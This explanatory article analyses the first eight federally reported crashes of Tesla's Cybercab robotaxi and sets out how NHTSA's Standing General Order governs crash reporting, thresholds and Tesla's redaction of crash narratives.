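# The Tesla Cybercab's first eight reported crashes

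## What is the Cybercab, and how did it come to carry passengers in Austin?

The Tesla Cybercab is a two-seat electric car with no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla designed it as a robotaxi, or self-driving taxi, and it began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. By mid-November, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, had eight Cybercab crashes on file. Tesla must report certain crashes to the agency. Four of the eight happened in driverless robotaxi service, all at 5 mph (8 km/h) or less. The other four happened with a test driver aboard and driver assistance switched on, and in one of them a Cybercab hit a car at 53 mph (85 km/h). The news site Electrek published the count on 16 November, and AutoSpies' *Tesla's Cybercab Is Already Racking Up The Crashes* (2026) includes the opening of that report.

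That total mixes two versions of the car and two ways of driving it, and a crash means something different in each.

### The car and its two versions

The version that carries the public has butterfly doors that riders open from a phone app and that close by themselves, according to a rider's video described in Slashdot's *Tesla Launches Steering-Wheel-Free Cybercab Robotaxi In Austin* (2026). It has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, all of which federal standards generally require, according to Stanciuc's *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout* (2026). The Texas Tribune (2026) noted on launch day that passengers have no way to take control in an emergency.

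The Cybercab senses the road with cameras alone. Its main American rivals, Alphabet's Waymo and Amazon's Zoox, also use radar and lidar. Lidar (light detection and ranging) measures the distance to each surface directly by sending out pulses of laser light and timing their return. It also works in the dark because it supplies its own light. A camera records only an image, so software has to work out the distances. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has long held that cameras and software are enough. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, disagrees and treats object detection as a problem that other companies have already solved with more sensors. A count of crashes can't settle that argument because it doesn't show what, if anything, the cameras missed.

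Knowing how the bodywork is made helps in judging a Cybercab crash from a photograph. Lambert (2026) explains in *Tesla Cybercab loses its entire door panel in a Philadelphia crash* that the panels are unpainted plastic, molded with the color mixed in and held on by fasteners reached from the inside. The gold Cybercab in that story had lost the whole outer skin of its left door. The damage looks severe in the pictures, but the window glass was intact and the structure underneath did not look bent.

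Tesla has no permit to run automated vehicles in Pennsylvania, so a Cybercab in Philadelphia should have a human in charge, who needs a way to steer. Tesla therefore also runs a second version of the car with a steering wheel and pedals. According to Loynds, all four test-driver crashes involved this version, and they happened in Austin, Philadelphia, Tampa in Florida and Lehi in Utah. In early November 2026, roughly two dozen Cybercabs with temporary steering wheels and human test drivers were also on public roads around Detroit, working out of a Tesla collision repair shop in the suburb of Southfield, according to The Machine Record's *Tesla began testing approximately two dozen Cybercab robotaxis on public roads*.

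The eight reported crashes include four involving driverless Cybercabs, which had no steering wheel and in which nobody aboard could brake. The other four involved cars with a steering wheel and a person who could have hit the brake.

### Who has to act when something goes wrong

Engineers sort driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, using a standard from the engineering society SAE International. The levels mostly describe how the work of driving is divided between the human and the car, not how well the car drives. The simplest way to tell them apart is by who has to act when something goes wrong.

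At Level 2 the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human remains the responsible driver and must supervise the whole time, stepping in as soon as the system errs, even if it gives no warning. Level 3 lets the human look away under certain conditions, but they must take over when the system alerts them. At Level 4 the system does all the driving within set conditions, such as certain streets or weather, and if it fails it must bring the car to a safe stop without relying on a human. A Level 5 system does the same without being limited to set conditions.

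"Automated driving system" covers the top three levels. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV), in its *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, defines it as hardware and software that can together perform "the entire dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis, even if only in limited conditions. Level 2 driver assistance falls outside the definition because supervising is part of the task and a human does it. Texas reserves the term "automated vehicle" for cars capable of Level 4 or 5. A company that wants to run such cars commercially must state, among other things, that they can reach a "minimal risk condition", meaning the safest stop the car can manage, if the automated system breaks down.

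Tesla declared its own robotaxi software Level 4 in May 2026, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Just Certified Its Robotaxi as Level 4 Autonomous* (2026). The Texas system relies on self-declaration. The applicant acknowledges a written statement about the vehicle and certifies that the state police have a plan telling emergency crews how to deal with it. The authorization costs nothing and does not expire, and TxDMV lists no driving test among the requirements. "Level 4" on a Tesla robotaxi therefore indicates which party Tesla has made responsible for the driving, and is not a grade awarded for driving well.

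The two halves of the crash count correspond to these levels. In the driverless crashes, the automated driving system was responsible for avoiding the collision, unless a person was driving the car remotely. In the test-driver crashes, Level 2 driver assistance was engaged and the human behind the wheel was responsible. The software in the two cases is probably related, since *U.S. regulators are circling after Tesla’s Robotaxi launch included unexpected behavior* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes the robotaxi system as an unsupervised version of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the driver assistance that Tesla sells to ordinary owners. But a supervised crash is different evidence, because either someone else caused it or both the software and the person supervising it failed to prevent it.

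### From monitored Model Ys to empty front seats

Musk presented the Cybercab in October 2024 at the Warner Bros. studio in Burbank, California. Tesla's taxi service started without it, on 22 June 2025 in Austin, using the Model Y, the company's ordinary electric SUV, which has a steering wheel and pedals. The service began with about a dozen vehicles, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The first riders were mostly investors, analysts and influencers whom Tesla had invited. A Tesla employee sat in the front of each car as a safety monitor and could intervene. The monitors did not prevent every odd maneuver; Quiroz-Gutierrez describes a rider's video in which the car hesitates at an intersection, enters a lane meant for oncoming traffic and crosses a double yellow line.

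For the first seven months, Tesla kept a monitor in every car carrying the public. In December 2025 Musk announced that Tesla was testing cars with nobody inside, and rides without a monitor began on 22 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) reports that Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, wrote that this applied to "a few" vehicles in the fleet, so other cars still had monitors. Tesla later extended the service to Dallas, Houston and Miami, and then to Orlando and Tampa, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*.

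For most of the first year, outsiders could only estimate the size of Tesla's robotaxi fleet. In the fall of 2025, Musk had forecast 500 robotaxis in Austin alone by the end of that year, but he later lowered the number. The first official count came on 28 May 2026, when Texas began enforcing its new authorization law and operators had to list their vehicles. Insurance Journal's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026) reports that Tesla had 42 vehicles in the whole state and Waymo had 577.

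The first Cybercab left the production line at Tesla's Texas factory on 17 February 2026, according to TechRadar's *Tesla hails the arrival of its first Cybercab*. By 1 September, the state register listed 314 Tesla vehicles (269 Model Ys and 45 Cybercabs), according to Platform Aeronaut's *Tesla Robotaxi* (2026). Two days later, Tesla put Cybercabs into service after certifying to NHTSA that they met all federal safety standards. NHTSA immediately opened an inquiry into the certification.

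It is not certain whether the first riders paid. Smith (2026) wrote in *Tesla Cybercab Is Now Taking Paying Customers In Austin* that the launch was for paying customers. Stanciuc reported the same day that the service was open to the entire public but that Tesla had not said when it would start charging. NHTSA's term for the launch, "commercial deployment", fits either account. Fares seem to have begun by 14 September, because an Austin rider whose trip made the news that day had paid $20. The safest reading is that public rides began on 3 September and paid rides began then or within eleven days.

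### How many cars, where and when

The Texas register offers the best running count of Cybercabs, though its figures need careful interpretation. It listed 45 when service began and 573 by late October. On 17 November Tesla added another 200 in a single day, according to 凤凰网's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), a Chinese news report on the state's records. Cybercabs then outnumbered Model Ys in Tesla's Texas fleet, 773 to 734. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that a record 285 more on 26 November brought the total to 1,107. Electrek published its count of eight crashes on 16 November, so no car added to the register from 17 November onward can have had any of the driverless crashes among them.

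Registration is permission to carry passengers, and a registered car may be sitting in a parking lot. Tesla keeps the list itself, adding and deleting vehicles under its state authorization, and the entries do not show where a car operates or whether it has started work. There are signs that the gap is wide:

- At launch, the monitoring site RobotaxiTracker counted a little over 200 Tesla robotaxis running without monitors in all six cities then served. Texas alone had 314 on its register.
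- Riders had logged 518 different Cybercabs by late November, fewer than half of the 1,107 registered. This is a floor, since a car that nobody reports never enters the log, but it is also a cumulative tally and may well exceed the number working on any one day.
- In NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the document that opened the inquiry, the regulator estimated the Cybercab population at 1,000 while describing the cars in service as "a small number".

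According to Slashdot, Tesla had not published at launch how many Cybercabs carry passengers. Publishing that number would help readers interpret the crash count, because four driverless crashes among 45 busy cars would be a much higher rate per car than four among 500.

During the period of the eight crashes, Tesla offered driverless Cybercab rides to the public only in Austin, and at first only in limited areas of the city. Dallas became the second city on 19 November, according to Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. Elsewhere riders get a Model Y, and in the San Francisco Bay Area a driver supervises, as California's rules require. Only some of Tesla's mileage figures are therefore useful. For example, its first robotaxi safety report lists 608,130 miles driven by the Dallas fleet without a monitor between 22 January and 18 October 2026, but none of those miles can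 have come from public Cybercab rides. Riders in Austin could not request a Cybercab specifically. According to Smith, the car they got depended on the size of their group and on what was available.

Tesla at first stopped the Austin Cybercab service at 11 p.m. but now offers rides around the clock in every city it serves. Loynds finds the old curfew understandable for a car without lidar, because visibility is poorer at night. That is a reasonable inference, but it doesn't explain what changed when Tesla ended the curfew.

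As of mid-September, Tesla's robotaxis also did not use highways, and riders said that they avoided level railroad crossings. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour*, describes how the two restrictions affected the rider with the $20 fare, who wanted to go from a supermarket to a shopping district, both in north Austin and about ten minutes apart by highway. The Cybercab instead drove far south on surface streets, alongside a commuter rail line, until it could cross the tracks on a bridge, and the trip took 70 minutes. The app had shown him a price when he booked but no travel time.

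This was a nuisance for the rider. It also affects the crash record, because driverless Cybercabs drove their miles on city streets, while the test cars, with a human at the wheel, also drove on highways, including the one in Philadelphia where the 53 mph crash happened.

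## What happened in each of the eight crashes?

Tesla files a separate report with NHTSA for each crash, under a rule called the Standing General Order (SGO). Platform Aeronaut's *SGO Crash Reports*, an online table of these filings, shows that each report has set fields for facts such as the place, the car's speed and whether the automation was engaged. Each report also has a free-text account of the crash, called the narrative. Electrek went through the Cybercab filings for its article of 16 November. Most later coverage draws on that article, so two news sites that agree about one of these crashes may both be repeating Electrek's reading of the filings.

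The details below come from Loynds, AutoSpies and AutoPro's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026), an article on a Vietnamese car news site.

| Place | Month (2026) | Cybercab's speed | What happened | Aboard | Injury | Narrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | September (inferred) | 5 mph | Cybercab drove into a pothole | No driver | None | Public (inferred) |
| Austin | September (inferred) | 5 mph or less | Another car hit the Cybercab in a parking lot | No driver | None | Public (inferred) |
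| Austin | September (inferred) | 5 mph or less | Another vehicle ran into the back of the Cybercab in traffic | No driver | None | Public (inferred) |
| Austin | September (inferred) | 3 mph | Cybercab crossed a sidewalk and drove off the curb | No driver | None | Public (inferred) |
| Austin | September | 5 mph | Not stated | Test driver | Minor, with hospital treatment | Redacted |
| Lehi, Utah | September | 11 mph | Cybercab hit an SUV | Test driver | No hospital treatment; probably minor | Redacted |
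| Tampa, Florida | September | Not stated | Not stated | Test driver | Property damage | Redacted |
| Philadelphia | September | 53 mph | Cybercab hit a passenger car on a highway | Test driver | "Unknown" | Redacted |

These accounts do not include the number of riders in the driverless cars or whether anyone sat beside the test drivers. The "public" entries are inferred from AutoPro, which reports that Tesla withheld the narratives of the four test-driver crashes and mentions no redaction in the others. The inference also rests on details such as a sidewalk crossing, which would be hard to get without a narrative.

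### The driverless crashes

In two of the driverless crashes the Cybercab's own movement caused the contact, and in the other two another driver ran into it.

One Cybercab drove into a pothole in Austin at 5 mph. Tesla has reported at least one other pothole strike as a crash, also in September 2026. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces the filing, in which a Model Y with two riders aboard drove over a pothole near a work zone in Dallas at about 29 mph. The filing lists the pothole as an "other fixed object". No other road user was involved in either crash. Whether a careful human would have steered around the Austin pothole depends on its size and visibility.

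Another Cybercab crossed a sidewalk and dropped off the curb at 3 mph. This looks like the clearest driving error among the four. Cars often cross sidewalks to leave driveways and parking lots, but the curb is normally lowered there, so a car that drops off a curb has probably taken the wrong route. There is no mention of a pedestrian nearby. Tesla is responsible for the error, but its software may not have made it. Loynds notes that Tesla's remote operators caused some of the company's forty-odd robotaxi crashes, and he does not say who or what was driving in this one.

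In the parking lot, another car hit the Cybercab, which suggests that the other driver caused the contact. Fault also depends on whether the Cybercab was moving and where it was. It would be blameless if the other car backed into it while it was parked, but less clearly so if it had stopped across a lane.

In the remaining driverless crash, another vehicle rear-ended the Cybercab in traffic. The driver behind is usually at fault in such crashes, because drivers have to leave enough room to stop. A car that brakes sharply for no visible reason can share the blame, which is a common concern with automated cars, but nothing in Loynds's account suggests the Cybercab did this.

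AutoPro describes all four as light scrapes in parking lots or at narrow intersections. That description fits the parking-lot crash and perhaps the rear-end collision, but not hitting a pothole or a curb, so Loynds's more specific list is the better source.

### The test-driver crashes

Much less is known about the other four crashes, although they include the fastest one and the only reported injuries. Tesla withheld all four narratives as confidential business information, leaving only the city, the injury category, usually a speed, and sometimes the other vehicle.

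AutoPro says these crashes happened in states that had not yet permitted robotaxis. That can't be right for Austin or Tampa, because Tesla was already running a robotaxi service in both cities when the Cybercab launched. A Cybercab crash in Austin can therefore belong to either group, and we can't tell from the city alone whether a human was at the wheel.

The Philadelphia crash stands out for the Cybercab's speed, 53 mph. Electrek's article, as reproduced by AutoSpies, places the crash in Philadelphia, though Loynds mentions it in the same sentence as the Florida crash, which could lead a reader to place it in Tampa. The Cybercab's speed alone doesn't show how hard the two cars hit. The difference in their speeds would have been only 8 mph if the other car was moving in the same direction at 45 mph, but the full 53 mph if it had stopped. Nothing published about the crash shows which is closer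 to what happened.

In Lehi, a Cybercab hit an SUV at 11 mph. In Austin, a crash at 5 mph led to a minor injury and hospital treatment. Public information doesn't show what the Cybercab hit or what hit it. For Tampa, Loynds reports only property damage.

It is unclear who was at fault in any of the four crashes. Even "hit an SUV" is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the Dallas filing's entry for what the car crashed with identifies the other party but doesn't show who ran into whom. A writer who has only that entry and a speed could easily turn "crash with SUV" into "hit an SUV". The wording for Philadelphia is firmer because Electrek itself wrote that the Cybercab hit the car, but the other driver may have cut in front of it or braked suddenly. It is also unknown whether any of the test drivers tried to brake or steer before the impact. If one did and still crashed, that would count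 against the software more heavily than a crash in which the driver wasn't watching.

The Cybercab's movement caused the contact in two of the eight crashes, and apparently in two more (Lehi and Philadelphia). Other drivers caused it in two. There is no basis for saying whether the Cybercab's movement or another driver caused the contact in the test-driver crashes in Austin and Tampa.

### Who was hurt

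Press accounts conflict on the injuries. The Turkish technology site Webtekno, in *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, writes that both crashes with reported injuries happened during high-speed tests with a test driver. Loynds describes an injury at 5 mph in Austin, an 11 mph crash in Lehi that put nobody in the hospital, and an "unknown" entry for the 53 mph crash.

The two versions can mostly be reconciled. The injury entry in these filings combines the injury's severity with whether it led to hospital treatment. The Dallas pothole crash, for example, is listed as "minor w/ hospitalization". Loynds may have written that nobody in Lehi was hospitalized because that crash was listed as a minor injury without hospitalization. If so, the two injury crashes are the ones in Austin and Lehi. Both had a test driver, as Webtekno reports, and only the words "high-speed" are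 wrong.

That mistake would be easy to make. AutoPro also calls all four test-driver crashes high-speed, although only the Philadelphia crash is known to have been. If Loynds's figures are right, at most one of the four was a high-speed injury crash, because the Austin and Lehi crashes were slow and the Tampa crash, whose speed is missing, involved property damage but no injury.

The pothole crash and the crash with the hospital visit both happened in Austin at 5 mph, so they could conceivably be the same event, in which case the injured person was a rider rather than someone in a test. A separate count of the federal data makes this unlikely. The Substack newsletter Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counted 15 driverless Tesla crashes in August and September and reported one injury crash with hospitalization among them. That was the Dallas Model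 Y crash, so a Cybercab rider who went to the hospital would have made a second. AutoPro also says that the driverless Cybercab crashes injured nobody.

Most likely, the driverless crashes caused no reported injuries and two test-driver crashes caused minor ones. The outcome of the fastest crash is unknown. When Tesla filed its report, it had not established whether anyone was hurt, so that crash should be counted neither as an injury crash nor as an injury-free one.

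The "hospitalization" category does not show that a hospital admitted anyone. The Machine Record quotes the narrative of the Dallas case, in which one customer "alleged they sought medical care", and that was enough for the category. The Austin test crash may have involved something similar, which would make a hospitalization entry at 5 mph less surprising. It is also unclear whether the person hurt in Austin was the test driver, a passenger, or someone outside the Cybercab.

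### The Cybercab without its door panel

The best-known picture of a crashed Cybercab probably shows none of the eight crashes. A Reddit user photographed the gold Cybercab, which had lost its left door skin, in early October on South Broad Street in Philadelphia, a little over a mile south of City Hall. Lambert, writing on 7 October, dated the crash to that week. The other damage was light, with crumpled trim below the door and scuffs toward the rear.

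The person who took the pictures did not see the crash but guessed from the damage that it happened at low speed. One photograph shows a dark sedan right behind the Cybercab, but it is unclear whether the sedan was involved. It is also unknown who was at fault, whether anyone was hurt, or whether Tesla's software was driving.

Only one of the eight filings comes from Philadelphia, and it is a poor match for the photographs. It describes a crash at 53 mph on a highway, which AutoPro dates to September. The photographs show a car on a city street in October, with damage that suggests a gentle collision. Loynds mentions two Cybercab incidents in the Philadelphia area, but his list of places puts only one of the four test-driver filings there, with the others in Austin, Lehi and Tampa. His second Philadelphia incident must therefore be the one in the photographs.

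The door-panel crash is therefore best treated as a ninth known Cybercab crash, not included in the federal count as of mid-November. It may appear in a later release or never appear, because the reporting rule covers only certain crashes, and Tesla may not have had to report this one if the human was driving without assistance.

### Two months of service, or four weeks?

The eight crashes almost certainly all happened within one month, though news coverage commonly presents them as the Cybercab's record over its first two months. Webtekno writes that they happened in the two months after the Austin launch, and AutoPro's headline gives the same span. Electrek's article opens more carefully, stating that eight crashes were on file barely two months after public rides began, which is true whatever the dates of the crashes.

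The federal data run well behind events. When NHTSA released the figures on 16 November, the Cybercab had been in service for about ten and a half weeks, but the release did not cover all of that time. At the beginning of September, the newest crashes in Platform Aeronaut's table dated from July. Motorhead's count from the November data suggests a similar delay. It lists three driverless Tesla crashes a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. These add up to 24, the newsletter's total for all driverless crashes, which leaves none for October. It is far more likely that the data stop at the end of September than that Tesla's driverless fleet had no crashes in October after fifteen in the previous two months.

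The four driverless Cybercab crashes happened in robotaxi service, which started on 3 September. If the data end on 30 September, all four happened within 28 days, and they make up four of the six driverless crashes that Tesla reported for September, with the Dallas Model Y crash as a fifth. That would be about one Cybercab crash a week. If the four were spread over the whole time up to publication, the rate would be about one every two and a half weeks.

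The 573 Cybercabs on the late-October register are therefore the wrong fleet to compare with the four crashes, because hundreds of them may not have carried any passengers during the weeks in question.

The launch is the wrong starting point for the test-driver crashes because those cars were not part of the passenger service. Opening the service to riders in Austin had no obvious bearing on the risk to a test driver in Utah. AutoPro dates all four crashes to September, but the filings give no day, so any of them could have happened on the 1st or 2nd, before the Cybercab had carried any member of the public. The Machine Record's timeline lists the Dallas crash as "2026-09-01", but the day is evidently a placeholder.

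If AutoPro's dates are right, the federal count includes no test-driver crashes from before September and then four in a single month, even though the first production Cybercab left the factory in February. Tesla may have put many more test cars on the road around that time, or it may have reported earlier crashes without identifying the car as a Cybercab. Chance could also explain some of the pattern, since the numbers are small.

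The September figure may still rise, because Tesla has a history of reporting crashes late. In a 2025 letter to the company, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, NHTSA wrote that it had identified numerous Tesla reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. The eight Cybercab crashes are those Tesla reported in time for the November release, and a later release could add others that had already happened by then.

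## Which crashes must Tesla report, and what does the public get to see?

The Standing General Order requires companies to report information about crashes but does not set a safety standard. NHTSA first issued it in 2021, when it had few timely sources of information about crashes in automated cars, and has amended it three times since. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025, six days before Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, so all of Tesla's robotaxi crashes fall under the same rules. Waymo's record includes crashes reported under an earlier version, which required companies to report every crash involving an automated driving system, however small, according to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026).

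### What triggers a report

The order binds only the companies NHTSA names in it. There were 106 in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). Private owners do not have to report anything. Tesla has to report both as the maker of its cars and as the operator of its robotaxis.

A crash can be reportable if it happened on a publicly accessible road in the United States and the automation was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts. The 30-second window stops a company from leaving out a crash because the system switched off, or the driver grabbed the wheel, just before impact. It also means the software may not have been driving at impact, as when a test driver takes over and hits something 20 seconds later.

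The order also defines a crash broadly, to include any contact with another road user or property that causes or allegedly causes damage or injury. A robotaxi can be "involved" in a crash without touching anything, for example if its braking makes two other cars collide.

The deadline runs from when the company has "notice", meaning information from any source, including a customer complaint or a news story, even if unverified. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

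### The thresholds for the two kinds of automation

How bad a crash must be before Tesla has to report it depends on the kind of automation.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| Someone goes to a hospital for treatment | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
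| An air bag deploys in any vehicle | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| Any vehicle needs towing away | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days, but only if the car also has an automated driving system |
| None of the above, and damage probably exceeds $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, and the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
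| Damage of $1,000 or less, and another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |

Tesla had to report the pothole and curb crashes regardless of repair cost, because the Cybercab was the only vehicle involved. In the other two driverless crashes, another vehicle hit the Cybercab and nobody was reported hurt, so Tesla had to report them only if it expected more than $1,000 of damage or a vehicle needed towing. $1,000 is a low threshold for car repairs, and Tesla may also have reported a crash when it didn't have to.

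This rule biases the driverless record against the Cybercab. NHTSA writes that it designed the limits to filter out many incidents in which another vehicle hit a stationary automated car. A scrape that is cheap to repair can therefore go unreported if another driver caused it, but not if the Cybercab did. Other drivers may well have caused more than two in four of the bumps that driverless Cybercabs had in September, counting any that went unreported.

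The test-driver crashes had to meet much stricter criteria to be reportable. Only the Austin crash clearly met them, because it led to hospital treatment. The Lehi crash put nobody in the hospital, and Loynds mentions only property damage in Tampa, which isn't enough to make a Level 2 crash reportable. Unless Tesla reported these two voluntarily, they must have met another criterion, most likely an air bag deployment. A tow would also count if Tesla considers its test Cybercabs equipped with an automated driving system, since the towing rule applies whether or not the system was on. The Tampa crash was therefore probably worse than "property damage" suggests. The Philadelphia crash, at 53 mph, could easily have involved an air bag deployment or a tow, and a hospital visit can't be ruled out.

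The two groups of four are therefore not comparable. If a test driver's Cybercab had dropped off a curb at 3 mph with driver assistance on, Tesla would not have had to report it. The test cars may have had any number of minor bumps that Tesla never reported to NHTSA.

It is also unclear whether the test cars' systems count as driver assistance or automated driving. The order counts a prototype as an automated driving system even with a safety operator aboard, so if Tesla's test drivers were supervising software meant to run without them, the stricter rules for automated driving arguably apply. Tesla reported the systems as driver assistance, which may be correct, depending on which software the cars were running. But NHTSA acknowledges on its public page about the order, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that companies misclassified each kind of system as the other under earlier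 versions.

### What the form records

Five entries on the form matter most for the Cybercab. All of them need some care.

**Speed before the crash** is not speed at impact, since a car traveling at 53 mph may have braked hard before it hit anything.

**Engagement status** records the highest level of automation used at any point in the 30-second window, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), a guide to the data files written for the previous version of the order. It does not show what was driving at the moment of impact. Motorhead found five Tesla robotaxi crashes in which a remote operator was driving, according to the narratives, but Tesla had listed its system as "verified engaged" in all five. That entry can be correct if the system was engaged at another point in the window, but it can lead a reader to blame the software for a human's mistake.

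**Operator type** shows whether an ordinary owner, a company employee in the car, someone working remotely, or nobody was responsible for any part of the driving. The "remote" category covers both people who drive the car from elsewhere and people who only advise it. The category is also not reliably marked. In two of the five crashes that Motorhead found, Tesla had not marked a remote operator, and only the narrative revealed one.

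In the **Highest injury severity alleged** field, the company reports the worst injury that anyone has claimed, without having to confirm it. NHTSA added "alleged" to the field's name in 2023. The entry can change later. Fortune (2026) gives the example of a robotaxi that hit an SUV at 2 mph during a right turn in July 2025. Tesla first reported "property damage only" and later updated the report to show that someone had been hospitalized.

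The rules for updates are weaker than that example suggests, because Tesla must revise a report for materially new injury information only if it first reported the crash under the five-day rule. If Tesla learned that a rider in one of the driverless Cybercabs had gone to a hospital, the crash would then meet the five-day rule and need a new report. A sore neck that the rider treated at home apparently would not require one. Companies also don't have to seek out missing information, so the "unknown" injury entry for Philadelphia could remain permanently without breaking any rule.

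**The narrative** describes the crash, and companies can also use it for relevant details that have no field of their own, such as the timing of a traffic signal, according to NHTSA.

### From the crash to the public file

A Cybercab dropped off a curb in September, but NHTSA did not publish the report until 16 November. Tesla runs the fleet and can monitor it remotely, so it probably knew about the crash within hours. Because nobody was hurt, its report was not due until 15 October.

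The month between those last two dates is routine. According to the release log in NHTSA's guide, each monthly release contains the reports received up to about the middle of the previous month. A driverless crash on 3 September, the day the service opened, could therefore take 74 days to become public, and one on 30 September could take 47. The driverless record stops in September because reports on minor driverless crashes that Tesla learned about in October were due in mid-November, too late for that month's release. Those reports should become public in mid-December.

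A report can also miss its release. In 2023, for example, a system fault kept a Zoox report out of the March files, and it appeared in April.

The five-day deadline gets information about serious crashes to NHTSA sooner, but the public still has to wait for the same monthly release that covers other crashes. Until 2025, companies had one day to report deaths, hospital cases and crashes involving vulnerable road users. NHTSA extended the deadline to five days because the shorter one forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often didn't begin its follow-up for several days.

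These dates also make it less likely that the door-panel crash Lambert described will appear in a later release. If Tesla had considered it reportable under the Level 2 rules, Tesla would have had to report it by about 12 October, in time for the November files.

Before publishing a report, NHTSA removes the day of the crash and the last six characters of the vehicle identification number. It also sorts crashes into separate files for automated driving systems, Level 2 systems and cases where the company didn't specify which was engaged. Someone who opens only the file for automated driving systems would probably find four of the eight Cybercab crashes.

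### How a month without crashes turned into three

Early counts can mislead, as the coverage of June 2026 shows. On 17 August, Alvarez (2026) reported in *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* that Tesla's latest filings showed a clean month. The article describes two crashes, though a quick reader could think there were none. In Austin, an SUV changing lanes hit another car and then a robotaxi waiting at a red light. In Dallas, a parked vehicle reversed into a robotaxi parked in an alley. Both robotaxis were stationary and empty, so the claim that they didn't cause the crashes was reasonable on the evidence available.

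By November, the count of driverless Tesla crashes in June had grown to three, according to Motorhead. Tesla may have learned of the third crash late or filed it late, or Alvarez may have missed it by counting only the monthly reports and not the five-day ones. It is unclear whether Tesla's software caused that crash, so the headline may no longer hold. The Cybercab's September figures are as recent now as the June figures were in August, so they may also change.

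Since June 2025, companies have not had to report every crash involving an automated driving system to NHTSA, so a month with two reported crashes may have had more. Alvarez also writes that companies must report all crashes, which was true of these systems only under the earlier rules.

### What Tesla withholds

A company can ask NHTSA to keep three entries secret as confidential business information: the version of the automation, whether the car was inside the conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative. It ticks a box for each. In the narrative, it must also bracket the words it considers confidential, and NHTSA asks for these claims to be "narrowly tailored". The company then sends a separate letter justifying the request. NHTSA withholds the text until its chief counsel decides, so a narrative can be redacted before anyone at the agency has agreed that it is a business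 secret.

Tesla makes this claim for nearly everything in its Level 2 reports. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that Tesla withholds the narrative in 99.9% of them, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. The four test-driver Cybercab reports fit this pattern. Tesla also files about 85% of the industry's Level 2 reports, covering nearly 4,000 crashes, though Lambert accepts that this share may reflect how many miles Tesla owners drive with the system on.

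Tesla's robotaxi narratives were also secret until May 2026. That month, all 17 narratives then on file, which covered crashes from July 2025 to March 2026, became public. Teslarati presents this as a disclosure by Tesla, though NHTSA may instead have rejected the company's confidentiality claims. According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, outsiders learned from the narratives that remote operators had been driving in at least two of the crashes, and that one had driven up a curb and into a metal fence.

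Tesla says the redactions protect confidential business information. That argument has some merit for a test car, because a competitor could learn from an account of how unreleased software behaved before a crash what Tesla is working on and where it is struggling. But it doesn't justify hiding a whole narrative, which would normally also include ordinary facts such as which car changed lanes. The argument is even weaker after May 2026, because Tesla's narratives of driverless crashes are now public and describe related software in a commercial service.

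Critics mostly object that secrecy makes it impossible to judge whether Tesla is fixing its problems. Electrek argued this while the robotaxi narratives were still hidden, and said that Waymo, by contrast, published detailed information about every incident. The objection now applies mainly to the Level 2 reports. As a result, the public can read the narrative of a Cybercab pothole incident at 5 mph, but not that of a Cybercab highway crash at 53 mph.

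Reporters have identified some of the crashes despite the redactions. The Level 2 reports still show the city, the month, the type of road, the car's speed and the time of day, so Lambert matches them with crashes that local news outlets covered. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes further matches from the same kind of investigation in November. The method depends on police and reporters having recorded the crash independently, which is likely when someone dies but much less likely for an 11 mph collision in Utah.

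### NHTSA's warnings about its own data

NHTSA warns that the reports may not be statistically representative of all crashes. The reports may be incomplete or unverified, and one crash can have several reports because a company updates its account or two companies file separately. Companies also don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive, so readers can't calculate crash rates from the reports alone.

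Some of these problems matter less for the Cybercab than for other cars. The count of eight probably doesn't include duplicates, because the crashes differ in place or circumstances. NHTSA also warns that a manufacturer may never hear about a crash in a privately owned car, particularly if the car can't send data back. Tesla runs the Cybercabs itself, so it should know when one crashes. The lack of verification matters more, because the public account of the driverless crashes is Tesla's own.

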